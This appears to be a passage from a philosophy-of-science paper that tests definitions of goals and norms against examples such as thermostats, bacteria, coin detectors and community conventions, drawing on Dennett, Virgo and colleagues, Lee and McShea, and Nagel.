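One test is to remove every clause of the definition that mentions utility, reward, optimality or variational free energy, and check whether the rest still defines what counts as success. Nothing is left if a system's goal is defined as whatever function it is best described as optimising. A rule that a room is acceptable between 18 and 22 degrees passes, because it uses none of these concepts.

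A critic might reply that this is a utility function in disguise, since we can write

u(T) = 1 if 18 ≤ T ≤ 22, and u(T) = 0 otherwise

We can represent any set of acceptable states with a function that assigns 1 to the states in the set and 0 to all others, but that doesn't mean the function defines the set. We could also assign 1 to every even number and 0 to every odd number, but "even" means divisible by two, and we don't need the function to find out whether six is even. In the room example, we worked out the function from the range of acceptable temperatures.

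If we use the function to calculate expected utility, we add the claim that the system should make success as probable as possible. Someone who defines success by the range can accept or reject that claim.

A definition can mention that a cell dies without a supply of energy, because that is a physical fact about cells. This doesn't make minimizing energy or free energy the norm. A cell at a fixed temperature and volume would have the least Helmholtz free energy at equilibrium, when it would be dead, so if less free energy were always better, death would be the cell's best state.

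A definition can pass the crossing-out test and still be incomplete. Oderberg and colleagues define a mistake without utility or free energy, but their definition doesn't determine what counts as success until someone says what the correct function is. Words such as "preferred" and "desirable" also need checking, because they may hide a utility function that the writer hasn't justified.

### Degree

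One test is whether a definition can rank failures or can only separate right behaviour from wrong. If the acceptable range is 18 to 22 degrees, rooms at 17 and 5 degrees both fail, and the range alone doesn't distinguish them. We could add that a room is worse the further it is from the range, which would make the second room worse because it is thirteen degrees out and the first is only one.

Comparing failures gets harder when a system can fail in several ways. Hill and colleagues judge biological actions by whether they are reliable, accurate, timely and effective. One clot might form promptly but grow too large, while another is the right size but forms late. There may be no answer to which is worse until we know more about the injury, and perhaps not even then. To pass this test, a definition must rank some pairs of failures but need not rank them all, just as a person can have preferences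 without ranking the loss of the pyramids against the loss of the panda.

A definition can pass both this test and the test of independence. If the ranking is transitive and covers every pair of a finite list of outcomes, we can number the outcomes to match it, and the numbers will be a utility function. But we would again work out the numbers from the ranking. In the example of the rooms, the ranking came from a distance in degrees.

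How well a system does is also different from how goal-directed it is. Nahas and Sachs describe how the biologists Jong Gwan Lee and Daniel McShea measure persistence, as how much more likely than chance an entity is to move back towards its goal after a disturbance. A missile could score highly on this measure even if it missed its target.

### Observer-independence

One test is whether two people who know the same physical facts about a system but have different interests must agree about whether it has succeeded. We run it by changing the observer's purposes, background knowledge or computing power while leaving the system alone. If the verdict changes, the norm depends on the observer.

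In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that agency can't pass a test that rules out arbitrary choices. They adopt four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of the goal. They argue that applying each condition requires an arbitrary commitment, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame. When a person holds a stick, we can draw the boundary to include the stick or leave it out. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables we put in our causal model. A system with a fixed rule for responding to inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

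Abel and colleagues' argument about goals matters most here. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so. A rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss such goals as meaningless, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for useful explanations. Abel and colleagues say the choice of principle is arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of frames and a proof for later work.

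The argument shows that inputs and outputs alone don't settle whether a system has a goal, which agrees with the theorem of McGregor and colleagues. It also shows that anyone who attributes a norm to a system should say where the system ends. But a realist, who thinks some systems have norms regardless of who observes them, can reply in several ways.

A reference frame, as Abel and colleagues describe it, includes the principle for deciding whether a system is meaningfully pursuing a goal. Any definition of goals supplies such a principle, so every definition counts as a frame. Whether whales are mammals also depends on a frame in this sense, because people had to decide what "mammal" means. Given that decision, the anatomy of whales determines whether they are mammals. A realist about goals must still show that the proposed definition is a good one, as zoologists can for "mammal" by pointing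 out how much else mammals have in common.

A realist can also use facts other than inputs and outputs. Two systems could behave identically but differ in ancestry or chemistry. Relative facts also need not be subjective. A car's speed depends on the frame of reference, but physicists agree on how to convert it between frames, and all frames agree on whether two cars collide. Similarly, a bacterium without food will starve whether or not we count the film of water around it as part of the bacterium.

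In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that Abel and colleagues make agency a property of a perspective and not of the system. Abel and colleagues accept this implication of their view, so the objection is fair but doesn't refute them. Kagan and colleagues suggest looking inside the system instead. They think an agent's own activity must change how it transforms information. Even this test may depend on how we describe the system, because they put on/off thermostats in their lowest class and "bang bang" thermostats in the next one up, though a bang-bang controller also switches fully on or off.

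Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, mostly because it is hard to say what the goal is. If a mouse runs through a maze to some cheese, its goal could be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. More generally, it is hard to tell a goal that consists of conditions p₁ to pₙ from one that also includes pₙ₊₁. They doubt that examining a system's internals would help. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that measures of goal-directedness capture only how well a formal model fits a system.

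This shows that existing measures depend heavily on how the researcher specifies the goal, but it is less clear that there are no facts to measure. We could test many of the questions about the mouse by experiment, for example by swapping the cheese for another piece or feeding the mouse first. We could presumably tell the networks apart by giving each one data from both tasks and checking which data it classified correctly. The experiment shows that those classifiers couldn't read the task from the weights, but the networks may still differ in what they learned to do. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves write that "absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence", and accept that the measures can be useful tools.

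How finely to specify a goal remains a problem for the realist, even in definitions that don't mention utility. For example, is a bacterium supposed to reach sugar, energy, or anything that binds to its receptors? A realist can admit that some of these questions have no answer. There may be no fact about whether a mouse is after cheese in general or only one kind of cheese, but it can still be a fact that the mouse is after food.

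### Explanatory gain

The last test is whether we can learn anything from the normative description that we can't learn from a physical one, or learn the same thing with less work. We should compare it with the best physical description available, because almost any normative description looks useful next to a poor physical one.

Consider a controller that receives one of ten ordered temperature readings and either heats or doesn't. A rule assigns one of the two actions to each reading, so the number of possible rules is

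2¹⁰ = 1,024

and it takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits to specify one of them. Now suppose we know that the controller heats below some cutoff and not above it. There are only eleven places for the cutoff, including the two at the ends, where it always heats or never does. Specifying one of them takes

log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits

The saving of about 6.5 bits is real, because only about one in 93 of the possible rules has this form. We have therefore learned something about the controller, but that may not be enough to say that it is trying to keep the room warm.

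But compression alone does not make a description normative. "Heat below this reading" is as much a physical rule as the list of ten responses. A controller with reversed wiring, like the earlier thermostat, follows the rule "heat above this reading", which also takes about 3.5 bits, so we can't tell from the compression which controller is working properly. Newton's laws compress a planet's positions far more, and a planet can't fail at anything.

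A better test would require a description of the system's goals to be shorter than the best description that doesn't mention goals. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* proposes to measure roughly this difference by comparing the shortest program for an agent's behaviour with the shortest utility function that the behaviour optimises. Every behaviour optimises a function that is always zero, and that function is very short, so the proposal adds to the function's length the number of bits needed to pick out the actual behaviour from the others that optimise the same function. A pocket calculator scores low, because saying that its goal is to give the right answers takes as long as saying what it does. A machine that made paperclips by whatever means worked would score very high.

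Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, made an early attempt to run such a comparison. They describe a device by how its inputs lead to outputs, and an agent by the function it optimises. If both are equally likely to begin with, the probability that a system is an agent is

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Here M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agents considered, and M_d is the same average for devices. The test case was a triangle moving around a grid. The devices responded only to the square in front of them and their own last move. The agents headed for one of four coloured balloons, with some chance of a wrong step.

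When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, −ln M_g was 11.31 and −ln M_d was 18.16. The difference of 6.85 makes the odds about 940 to one that the triangle was an agent. The method classified it as a device when it ran in circles or turned at walls, but still as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed. Random movement fitted both descriptions badly, and the method gave a 92 per cent probability that the triangle was a device.

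This definition does well on some of the other tests, since the triangle can take a wrong step and thirty wasted steps are worse than three. But it fails the test of independence, because it defines an agent as something that maximises a goal function, apart from occasional errors, and so leaves no room for a system that has a norm but isn't a maximiser. It also depends on the observer, as Orseau and colleagues intend. The only goals on their list were the four balloons, so the triangle that turned at walls could not have been classified as an agent whose goal was to avoid walls.

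Orseau and colleagues also note a problem that supports the point about compression. If the devices include every possible computer program, one of them could work out the best route to a balloon and follow it. We can then describe any agent as a device by adding a planner of fixed length, so describing it as an agent shortens the description by at most about that length. They suggest taking computing time into account to reduce this effect. Even so, a rule for pursuing a goal still maps inputs to outputs.

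Describing a system in terms of goals can be useful without showing that it has any. Bourrat and Barron note that "the heart is for pumping blood" can replace a book's worth of fluid dynamics and cell biology, but they don't think a heart is a good candidate for having goals. Such shorthand can also mislead. Biologists once believed that worker bees served the queen, so they overlooked how the workers collectively control her.

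Levin and Resnik rely on control as well as prediction. They cite an experiment in which a stimulus during the first 24 hours led a leg to regrow over a year and a half, and they treat such a large effect from a small intervention as a sign that the experimenters have found a good level of description. That may be so, but a large effect isn't enough to show that a system has a goal, since a skier can set off an avalanche with very little effort.

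A normative description is more convincing when it helps us find errors we would otherwise miss. Once we know that clotting should seal injuries, we can ask what platelets respond to as a sign of injury, and what else might produce the same sign and cause an unwanted clot. A physical description of the chemistry would also let us predict that clot, but it wouldn't give us a reason to call it a mistake.

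### Which tests conflict

The tests of explanatory gain and observer-independence conflict if describing a system's goals only saves effort, because the amount saved depends on the observer. A biologist saves a great deal of effort by describing a bacterium's goals, but someone who could easily follow its every molecule would save little. To pass both tests, a definition needs an explanatory gain that doesn't come from the observer's limitations.

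Explanatory gain also conflicts with possible error, because the better a norm predicts what a system does, the less often the system violates it. In the experiments of Orseau and colleagues, every wrong step makes it less likely that the triangle is an agent. But a heart that has never pumped properly still ought to pump, and we could not have found that out by predicting its behaviour. So a definition of norms shouldn't require the system to meet them most of the time.

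It is difficult to sharply exclude systems that have no goals if the same scale is used to exclude them and to measure degrees of goal-directedness. A marble in a bowl, for example, may score above zero on a scale of persistence. Lee and McShea accept that goal-directedness comes in degrees and leave it to philosophers to draw the line. Nahas and Sachs think this is reasonable for biologists who want a useful model, but they deny that a model's success without a line shows that no line exists. They also suspect that no single account can meet the needs of both biologists and philosophers, and that those needs may conflict directly.

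The purpose of a definition therefore determines which tests it can fail. A biologist can tolerate doubtful cases such as the flame, though a definition that gives norms to planets hasn't explained the contrast we started with. An engineer who wants to know whether a thermostat works can let the norm depend on the thermostat's owner. Someone who only needs to separate success from failure can do without degrees of success, and a philosopher can accept a true account that is of no use in a laboratory. But every definition has to allow for error, because a standard that a system can't fail to meet isn't a norm. Only someone willing to start with a utility function can give up independence.

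## Norms supplied by an observer, a designer or a community

The simplest way to give a system a norm is for someone outside it to say what counts as success. The owner of a thermostat can declare that the room should be between 18 and 22 degrees, and anyone with a thermometer can check whether it is. Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" isn't a problem here, because the owner doesn't claim to have derived the norm from physical facts. But nobody owns a bacterium, so it is less clear that we could use a norm of this kind to judge whether a bacterium has failed.

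### A set of acceptable states

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, make this idea exact. They describe an agent and its environment as two machines that affect each other in discrete steps, with no randomness. The agent has a set of states X, a rule r that gives its action in each state, and a rule u that gives its next state from its present state and its latest sensor reading. The environment has a set of states Y and a rule e. This rule takes the environment's present state and the agent's action, and returns a new state and a sensor reading. If the agent is in state x and the environment in state y, the next pair of states is

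h(x, y) = (u(x, s), y′), where (y′, s) = e(y, r(x))

An observer then chooses a good set G, which can be any set of pairs (x, y). For a thermostat, G would contain every pair in which the room is at an acceptable temperature. For an animal that regulates its body temperature, G would restrict the animal's own states instead.

A set of pairs is forward-closed if each pair in it leads to a pair in the set. A regulating set R is a nonempty forward-closed set inside G, so a system that starts in R stays in G forever. The agent is a good regulator if at least one regulating set exists.

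For example, suppose a room can only be at 17, 19, 21 or 23 degrees. A step with the heater on warms it by two degrees and a step with the heater off cools it by two, except that it can't go above 23 or below 17. The sensor reads "low" at 17 and 19 and "high" at 21 and 23. A correctly wired thermostat has the heater on after a low reading and off after a high one, and a reversed thermostat does the opposite. The eight possible pairs then change like this:

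| Heater and room now | Next, wired correctly | Next, wired in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| on, 17 | on, 19 | off, 19 |
| on, 19 | off, 21 | on, 21 |
| on, 21 | off, 23 | on, 23 |
| on, 23 | off, 23 | on, 23 |
| off, 17 | on, 17 | off, 17 |
| off, 19 | on, 17 | off, 17 |
| off, 21 | on, 19 | off, 19 |
| off, 23 | off, 21 | on, 21 |

If the owner accepts 19 and 21 degrees, G consists of the four pairs with those temperatures. With correct wiring, "on, 19" leads to "off, 21", which leads back to "on, 19", so these two pairs form a regulating set. The other two pairs in G don't belong to it. For example, if the heater is on when the room is at 21, the room goes to 23 before it recovers. With reversed wiring, the room eventually reaches 17 or 23 degrees and stays there, whichever pair in G it starts from, so there is no regulating set and the thermostat is not a good regulator. It fails without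 breaking any law of physics, although it was perfect according to the utility function we fitted to its behaviour earlier.

If the owner wanted the room at 17 or 23 degrees instead, the verdicts would be reversed, even though the table would be the same. The reversed thermostat would succeed, for example by keeping the heater on at 23, and the correctly wired one would fail because it always ends up alternating between 19 and 21.

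These definitions don't use utility or free energy. G is a list of states, and to find a regulating set we only need to know which pair follows which. Virgo and colleagues note that their argument resembles some versions of the free energy principle, which they were partly trying to understand, but they don't know whether there is a precise connection. However, the definitions don't allow for degrees of failure, so a system that leaves G for one step fails just as much as one that never comes back.

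### What the theorem adds

The title of the paper refers to a claim that Conant and Ashby made in 1970, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Virgo and colleagues prove something different, which is that an observer can interpret every good regulator as *having* a model. They define two maps:

ψ(x) = the environment states y for which (x, y) is in R

φ(x) = the environment states y for which (x, y) is in G

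ψ(x) is what the observer takes the agent to believe when it is in state x, namely that the environment is in one of those states. φ(x) contains the environment states in which the agent's goal is met. In the example, ψ(on) is {19} and ψ(off) is {21}, while φ is {19, 21} in both cases.

When the agent acts and gets a reading, its next belief must include every state the environment could now be in, given its previous belief, the action and the reading. The new belief may also include other states, as if the agent had forgotten something. An agent is a subjective good regulator if its beliefs change in this way, ψ(x) lies inside φ(x) for every x, and ψ(x) is non-empty for at least one x.

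By the theorem, R is a regulating set inside G exactly when ψ and φ make the agent a subjective good regulator. The proof matches the conditions one by one. R is forward-closed exactly when the beliefs change consistently, non-empty exactly when some ψ(x) is non-empty, and inside G exactly when each ψ(x) lies inside φ(x). So we can say that the thermostat believes the room is at 19 when the heater is on. It heats, gets a high reading and switches off, and then believes the room is at 21.

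The theorem also applies to a doorstop, which has only one state and so has one belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such models trivial, and contrast the doorstop with a detective whose beliefs change as clues come in. They leave a general account of what makes a model non-trivial to later work. We could also choose the states in which a planet remains bound to its star as a good set. The planet would then be a good regulator if its orbit never left that set.

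So the definition does not exclude the planet, and Virgo and colleagues don't intend it to exclude anything. They write that the good set is "something imposed on the system by the observer", and that another observer might attribute different norms to the same system. The observer also chooses whether to call the thermostat or the room the regulator, because the definitions treat the two almost alike. For an organism, Virgo and colleagues suggest that the good set could stand in for what a biologist knows or suspects about its evolutionary history. The norm would then come from that history. The mathematics lets us state a norm precisely and check whether a system meets it, but it doesn't determine the good set G.

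### Choosing the goal that predicts best

Under Dennett's intentional stance, an observer should attribute to a system the goal that helps predict what it will do. *Intentional Systems* (1971) explains this with a chess computer. Its opponent could in principle predict its moves from the state of its circuits (the physical stance) or from its program (the design stance), but both are too complicated to use in practice. It is easier to work out the best move for a player who wants to win, and expect the computer to make it. *True Believers* (1981) gives the general method, which is to treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and desire given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires.

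The word "ought" is a problem if we want to use this method to define norms. Dennett's first guess is that a system desires survival, food, comfort, procreation, entertainment and the absence of pain, but the method doesn't justify this list. For unfamiliar creatures on another planet, he relies on natural selection, which would give us reason to expect behaviour suited to survival and propagation. The rats that craved the electrified rod show that the first guess can be wrong. Dennett allows for this by requiring a special story before we attribute a harmful desire, which for these rats is the laser.

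Dennett's method, as he first stated it, also fails the test of independence. In the 1971 paper, rationality means "optimal design relative to a goal or optimally weighted hierarchy of goals". Without the assumption of optimality, we can't derive any predictions. Dennett later says that we start from perfect rationality and revise downwards as needed, so it might be enough to assume that the system usually does something sensible, though we would then need a standard for what is sensible.

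### Is wanting only a convenience?

Dennett raises the objection to his own view that we could attribute beliefs and desires even to the lectern in his lecture room. It behaves exactly as it should if it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. McGregor and colleagues later proved that such attributions can be made for every system. Dennett rejects the lectern's desire because we invented it to fit what we already knew, that the lectern would stay put, so it doesn't help us predict anything.

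This makes the difference between a lectern and a person seem to depend on how much we know. An engineer who understands a thermostat doesn't need to suppose that it wants anything. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict people in the same way, by calculating the motion of every particle. If we have desires only because others find it useful to attribute them to us, apparently we have none from the Martians' point of view. Dennett's earlier work invites this reading, since he wrote in 1971 that adopting the stance is "pragmatic, and is not intrinsically right or wrong".

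He replies that we can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it would work is an objective fact. Suppose a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, and the Martians can predict each movement of his fingers. The stockbroker could have placed the order in countless other ways, with different movements and words, and the effect on the market would have been the same. If the Martians don't notice this, they are missing something real about the stockbroker, however good their predictions are.

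*Real Patterns* (1991) counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. Dennett considers pictures made of 900 black or white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If a picture shows five black squares with a few stray dots, describing the squares and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. The same holds for a chess-playing computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. You can predict what the computer will do by calculating the future of trillions of cells or by asking what White's best move is. Both methods usually give the right answer, but only the second is practical.

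I think this answers the charge that desires are imaginary. But the temperature controller showed that a short description need not be normative, and planets have very short descriptions. Dennett could say that physics alone predicts a planet's orbit, so talk of its desires adds nothing. But he accepts that the strategy works "at least a little bit" for lightning. An electrician told him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking the second-best, and this idea helped the electrician protect a water pump. Dennett thinks we would never finish separating the systems that really have desires from those that it is merely useful to treat that way.

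Errors are a bigger difficulty. Dennett accepts that two people can find different patterns in the same behaviour, each treating whatever doesn't fit as noise. If both patterns predict well, there may be no further fact about which is correct, and he writes that the choice "would indeed be up to the observer". In a footnote he describes two people who agree about everything a machine will do but interpret it as running different programs. They disagree about which of its outputs are mistakes, and he says there is no answer to which program it is really running.

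Suppose a machine accepts the numbers 1 to 8 and lights a lamp only for 3, 5 and 7. If it is supposed to detect odd numbers, its only mistake is at 1, and if it is supposed to detect primes, its only mistake is at 2. Both readings are equally accurate, and two people who hold them can agree perfectly about when the lamp will light. So even if we knew everything about how a bacterium behaves, we might not be able to tell which of its movements were errors.

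Dennett thinks that this ambiguity matters less for complicated systems. The mechanism of a simple thermostat could just as well control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about it is tied to temperature. If the thermostat could also detect people shivering, had information that Winnipeg is cold in December, and bought its own fuel, it would be hard to find any other job it could do without being rebuilt. For people, he considers the remaining ambiguity practically negligible. A bacterium has far fewer such connections to its surroundings than a person does, so this reply helps less with the case we started from.

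### Machines and the people who use them

We can usually settle which of an artefact's outputs are mistakes by asking what the artefact is for. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* points out that we make technical artefacts to attain practical goals, and that we can fail to attain goals, so the idea of such an artefact includes the difference between working properly and malfunctioning.

An artefact's purpose can change while the artefact stays the same. Dennett's *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988) describes a coin detector in an American drinks machine. The detector is supposed to accept US quarters, so it makes a mistake when it accepts a worthless metal slug of the right size and weight. Panama's quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984 have the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal as quarters, so the detector goes into the same physical state for either coin, in either country.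 In the United States, accepting a quarter-balboa is a mistake. If the owner of a Panamanian drinks business picks the detector for its ability to recognise quarter-balboas and installs it in Panama, accepting one is correct and accepting a US quarter is the mistake.

If the detector began to reject every coin, it would be useless in a drinks machine in either country, but it would still work as a doorstop, one of the other uses Dennett suggests for it.

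These norms come from outside the device, but they aren't arbitrary. Once we know who is using the detector and for what, we can test whether it does the job, and even people who dislike the owner's purpose must accept the result. Dennett considers a less clear case, in which the detector reaches Panama by accident and accepts a quarter-balboa before anyone has decided to use it there. He thinks that this first acceptance would mean nothing, and that later ones would count as correct once someone had put the detector to use. That seems right to me, because a norm that depends on people's purposes shouldn't apply when they have no purpose for the detector.

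A planet can also have a norm supplied from outside. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, notes that the European Space Agency might use a planet's orbit to direct a spacecraft towards a comet, and that the orbit could serve this purpose better or worse. He calls this standard alien to the planet. An artefact's function likewise depends on the people who design, use and repair it, and he thinks the function would disappear without them. By contrast, a starving bacterium would presumably still be failing to find food even if there were no biologists.

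Derived norms also leave open where the users' own purposes come from. Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and John Searle hold that people's thoughts have original meaning, and that machines only derive theirs from people. Dennett disagrees, and treats a person as a much more sophisticated coin detector. On his view there needn't be any deeper fact about what a person means, just as there is none about whether the detector "really" recognises quarters or quarter-balboas. We therefore still need to explain either where original purposes come from or, if Dennett is right, how there can be derived purposes without any original ones.

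### Standards that a community keeps up

Some norms come from the same group that is subject to them. Nobody designed the rule about how close to stand to a stranger, for example, but people who break it get disapproving looks. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) defines such norms in a way that is meant to apply to people, animals and machines without assuming anything about their psychology. The paper builds on work by Westra and colleagues about norms in animals, and Anagnou and Salge want to use their definition to study groups of language models.

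Their definition has three criteria:

1. There is a regularity in the behaviour of a community.
2. The community maintains it socially. This requires that its members can affect one another, that they have a stake in something, and that they can affect each other's stakes through reward or punishment.
3. The regularity is one of several equilibria, so that similar communities in similar conditions can settle on different ones.

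Each criterion has a test. The first is whether the members' behaviour becomes more alike. The second is whether the regularity disappears when members can no longer reward and punish each other, though it still counts if it persists because the same community enforced it earlier. The third is whether the system settles on different regularities when it is run many times.

The second criterion excludes animals that all drink at the same waterhole because there is no other water. The third excludes races such as that between high-speed trading firms, which cut the round-trip time for signals between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13 and then to 8.5. Each firm's speed costs its rivals money, but firms in every such market end up racing towards the fastest speed possible. Sharecropping contracts in India meet the third criterion better, because almost everyone within a village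 divides the harvest on the same terms, but the terms differ between villages with similar soil and rainfall.

This definition does well on observer-independence. The norm depends on the community, but two anthropologists with different interests should get the same results from the tests if they agree on which behaviour to examine and which conditions count as similar. The definition also allows for error, because an individual can break the rule. It is less clear that the whole community can be wrong. If everyone gradually changed the rule about standing close to strangers, we would say that the norm had changed, not that they had all failed.

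By the third criterion, a convention isn't a norm if every group would settle on the same one. In one experiment that Anagnou and Salge discuss, pairs of language models drawn from a group of 24 each chose a name from a list of ten. They gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each group settled on a name, and different groups settled on different ones, so the shared name was a norm. But a later study with simulated agents found that, above a certain population size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. The convention is then no longer a norm, yet an agent that used the wrong word would presumably still lose points. The criterion seems to identify conventions that could have been different. Those are reasonable to study, but we can say that someone has broken a rule without using the criterion.

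### Does having a stake mean having a preference?

Anagnou and Salge describe a stake as something the agent "cares about, explicitly or implicitly", and punishment as something "against its wants", for example a reduction in "a value it seeks to maximise". This seems to put preferences, or even utility, into the definition.

Anagnou and Salge mention maximising a value only as an example of how punishment might work, so we can remove utility without changing any of their criteria. The wants are harder to remove. They say that agents only need to act *as if* they care. Under their behavioural test, an agent has a stake in something if it changes its behaviour when that thing is "affected or threatened". Taken literally, this test is too weak, since a marble changes its behaviour when someone tilts its bowl but has no stake in the bowl's angle. The test also can't distinguish reward from punishment,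 because both change what an agent does.

To tell them apart, we need to know which changes the agent tries to cause and which it tries to avoid. Anagnou and Salge supply this when they say that an agent adapts its behaviour to avoid punishment "in line with its goals". But an agent that reliably avoids losing points, and works to gain them, is already disposed to choose more points over fewer, and this disposition is a preference, though it needn't be conscious and falls well short of a utility function.

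I think the definition does presuppose something like preference. An account of social norms can reasonably assume that the members of a group already want things, but the definition then can't explain what it is for an individual to want something, and it gives no norm to a bacterium on its own. Anagnou and Salge trace the stakes of animals back to biological drives, such as those for survival and access to resources. They say that language models have only "as-if" stakes, which come from their instructions and training, because such models have no metabolism and don't exist precariously. If they are right about animals, a community can decide how its members should greet each other or divide a harvest only because something has already made hunger bad for them.

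## Goals defined by how a system corrects disturbances

We could define a system's goal as whatever state it returns to after a disturbance. If a current carries a bacterium away from sugar, the bacterium starts drifting towards the sugar again. A planet wouldn't have a goal under this definition, because it doesn't go back to its old orbit after a passing star tugs it into a new one. The definition doesn't mention utility or free energy. It also doesn't require anyone to choose the goal, which makes it suitable for a bacterium, whose goal isn't chosen by people in the way they can choose goals for thermostats, drinks machines and one another.

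### Feedback, persistence and plasticity

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a machine that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, writes that the project failed but led Wiener to think of purpose as negative feedback, in which a system acts to narrow the gap between its goal and the current state. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth published the idea in *Behavior, purpose and teleology* (1943). The paper describes any object by the changes it produces in its surroundings (its outputs) and the outside events that modify it (its inputs). This lets researchers study an animal and a torpedo in the same way, without asking whether either has a mind.

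Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950, and later the philosopher Ernest Nagel, identified persistence and plasticity as the two marks of goal-directed behaviour. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) illustrates both with a torpedo that homes in on the sound of a ship. It shows persistence by turning back towards the ship after a pod of whales diverts it and then leaves, and plasticity by finding the ship whether launched from the south or the west. Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which the body keeps at about 90 per cent whether we have been drinking or sweating.

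### A thermostat in cold weather

A heated room shows how much these two features can establish. Suppose the room loses 0.1 °C per hour for each degree by which it is warmer than the outside, and the heater adds up to 3 °C per hour. If T is the temperature of the room, T₀ the temperature outside and p the heater's power as a fraction of the maximum, then

change in T per hour = 3p − 0.1(T − T₀)

The room holds steady when the two terms are equal. At 5 °C outside, a room at 20 °C loses 1.5 degrees an hour, so the heater must run at half power. At minus 5 it loses 2.5 degrees an hour and needs 83 per cent. At minus 15 it would lose 3.5, which is more than the heater can supply. Here is how a room with a thermostat set to 20 °C compares with one whose heater is stuck at half power:

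| Outside | Power needed to hold 20 °C | Thermostat: room settles at | Fixed heater: room settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 50% | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| −5 °C | 83% | 20 °C | 10 °C |
| −15 °C | 117% | 15 °C | 0 °C |

On the mildest day, both rooms are persistent. Suppose someone opens a window until each room has cooled to 17 °C. The thermostat turns its heater up to full power and brings the room back to 20 °C in less than two hours. The fixed heater's output stays the same, but a cooler room loses heat more slowly, so this room also warms, reaching about 18.2 °C after five hours and getting ever closer to 20 °C. We have to change the weather to see the difference between them. When it is −5 °C outside, the thermostat still brings its room to 20 °C, while the other room cools to 10 °C.

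The coldest day is a problem for the simple definition of a goal as whatever state a system returns to. With the heater at full power, the room settles at 15 °C and returns to 15 °C if we warm or cool it slightly, so by this definition the system's goal that day is 15 °C and the system has achieved it. We would rather say that the system is still directed at 20 °C and is missing its goal, because the room would settle at 20 °C at any outside temperature from minus 10 to 20 °C. An improved definition is that a system's goal is the state it would reach across a wide range of conditions. A system can then have a goal that it isn't reaching, even if conditions never improve enough for it to do so.

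But the improved definition also makes it easy to find a goal for the fixed heater. Its room always settles 15 degrees above the outside temperature, so we could say its goal is a difference of 15 degrees.

### Nagel's independence condition

Nagel had a similar worry about a marble in a bowl. It is both persistent and plastic, but he did not want to count it as goal-directed. Following Sommerhoff, he added a third requirement, which *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited* states as the condition that the variables controlling the process be independent over the normal range of their values. In other words, the laws of nature alone must not tie the disturbed variable to the one that compensates for it.

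In the room with the thermostat, the weather disturbs the temperature and the heater compensates. Nothing in physics prevents a heater from running at half power when it is minus 5 outside, as the fixed heater shows. The two variables are independent, and they match only because someone has connected the heater to a thermostat. In the bowl, the disturbance is the marble's displacement x from the lowest point, and what compensates is the force that pushes it back. Near the bottom of the bowl this is

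F = −kx

where k depends on the marble's weight and the curve of the bowl. If you move the marble two centimetres up the side, you have thereby fixed the force. It can't be two centimetres up with no force on it, so the variables are not independent and the marble has no goal. The fixed heater fails for the same reason, because what restores the difference of 15 degrees is the loss of heat, which depends directly on that difference.

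The condition gives the right answers here, but they depend on what we hold fixed. Once the thermostat is connected, the room's temperature determines the heater's power just as strictly as the marble's position determines the force on it. We call the variables independent because we can imagine different wiring. But we can also imagine a bowl with a flat bottom, where no force pushes a displaced marble back, and Nagel needs to explain why we may vary the wiring but not the bowl. Lee and McShea report his view that a torpedo is goal-directed because it has several parts that respond to changes in one another, and the ball does not. This is a real difference, but an avalanche also has many parts that respond to one another.

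### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea set aside the search for a definition and asked how persistent and plastic particular systems are. To measure persistence, they count the moves an entity makes, N, and the moves that take it closer to the goal, G. They then correct for R, the probability that something moving at random in the same place would move closer:

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

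On an open line, R is 0.5, so P is zero for random movement and one for something that never takes a wrong step. Near the wall of a dish, R is larger because most of the available directions lead toward the food at the centre, even for a bacterium that ignores it.

They measure plasticity by plotting the length of each path against its starting distance from the goal. If S is the slope of the best-fitting line, then

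Q = 1/S

Something that always goes straight to the goal has a slope of one and so a plasticity of one.

They applied both measures to recordings of *E. coli* in a narrow channel, where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily from one end to the other. Persistence was around 0.04 over most of the channel, which by the formula means that about 52 of every 100 half-second moves went up the gradient and 48 went down. Plasticity was 0.714 for one finishing line and 0.502 for another, nearer the top of the gradient.

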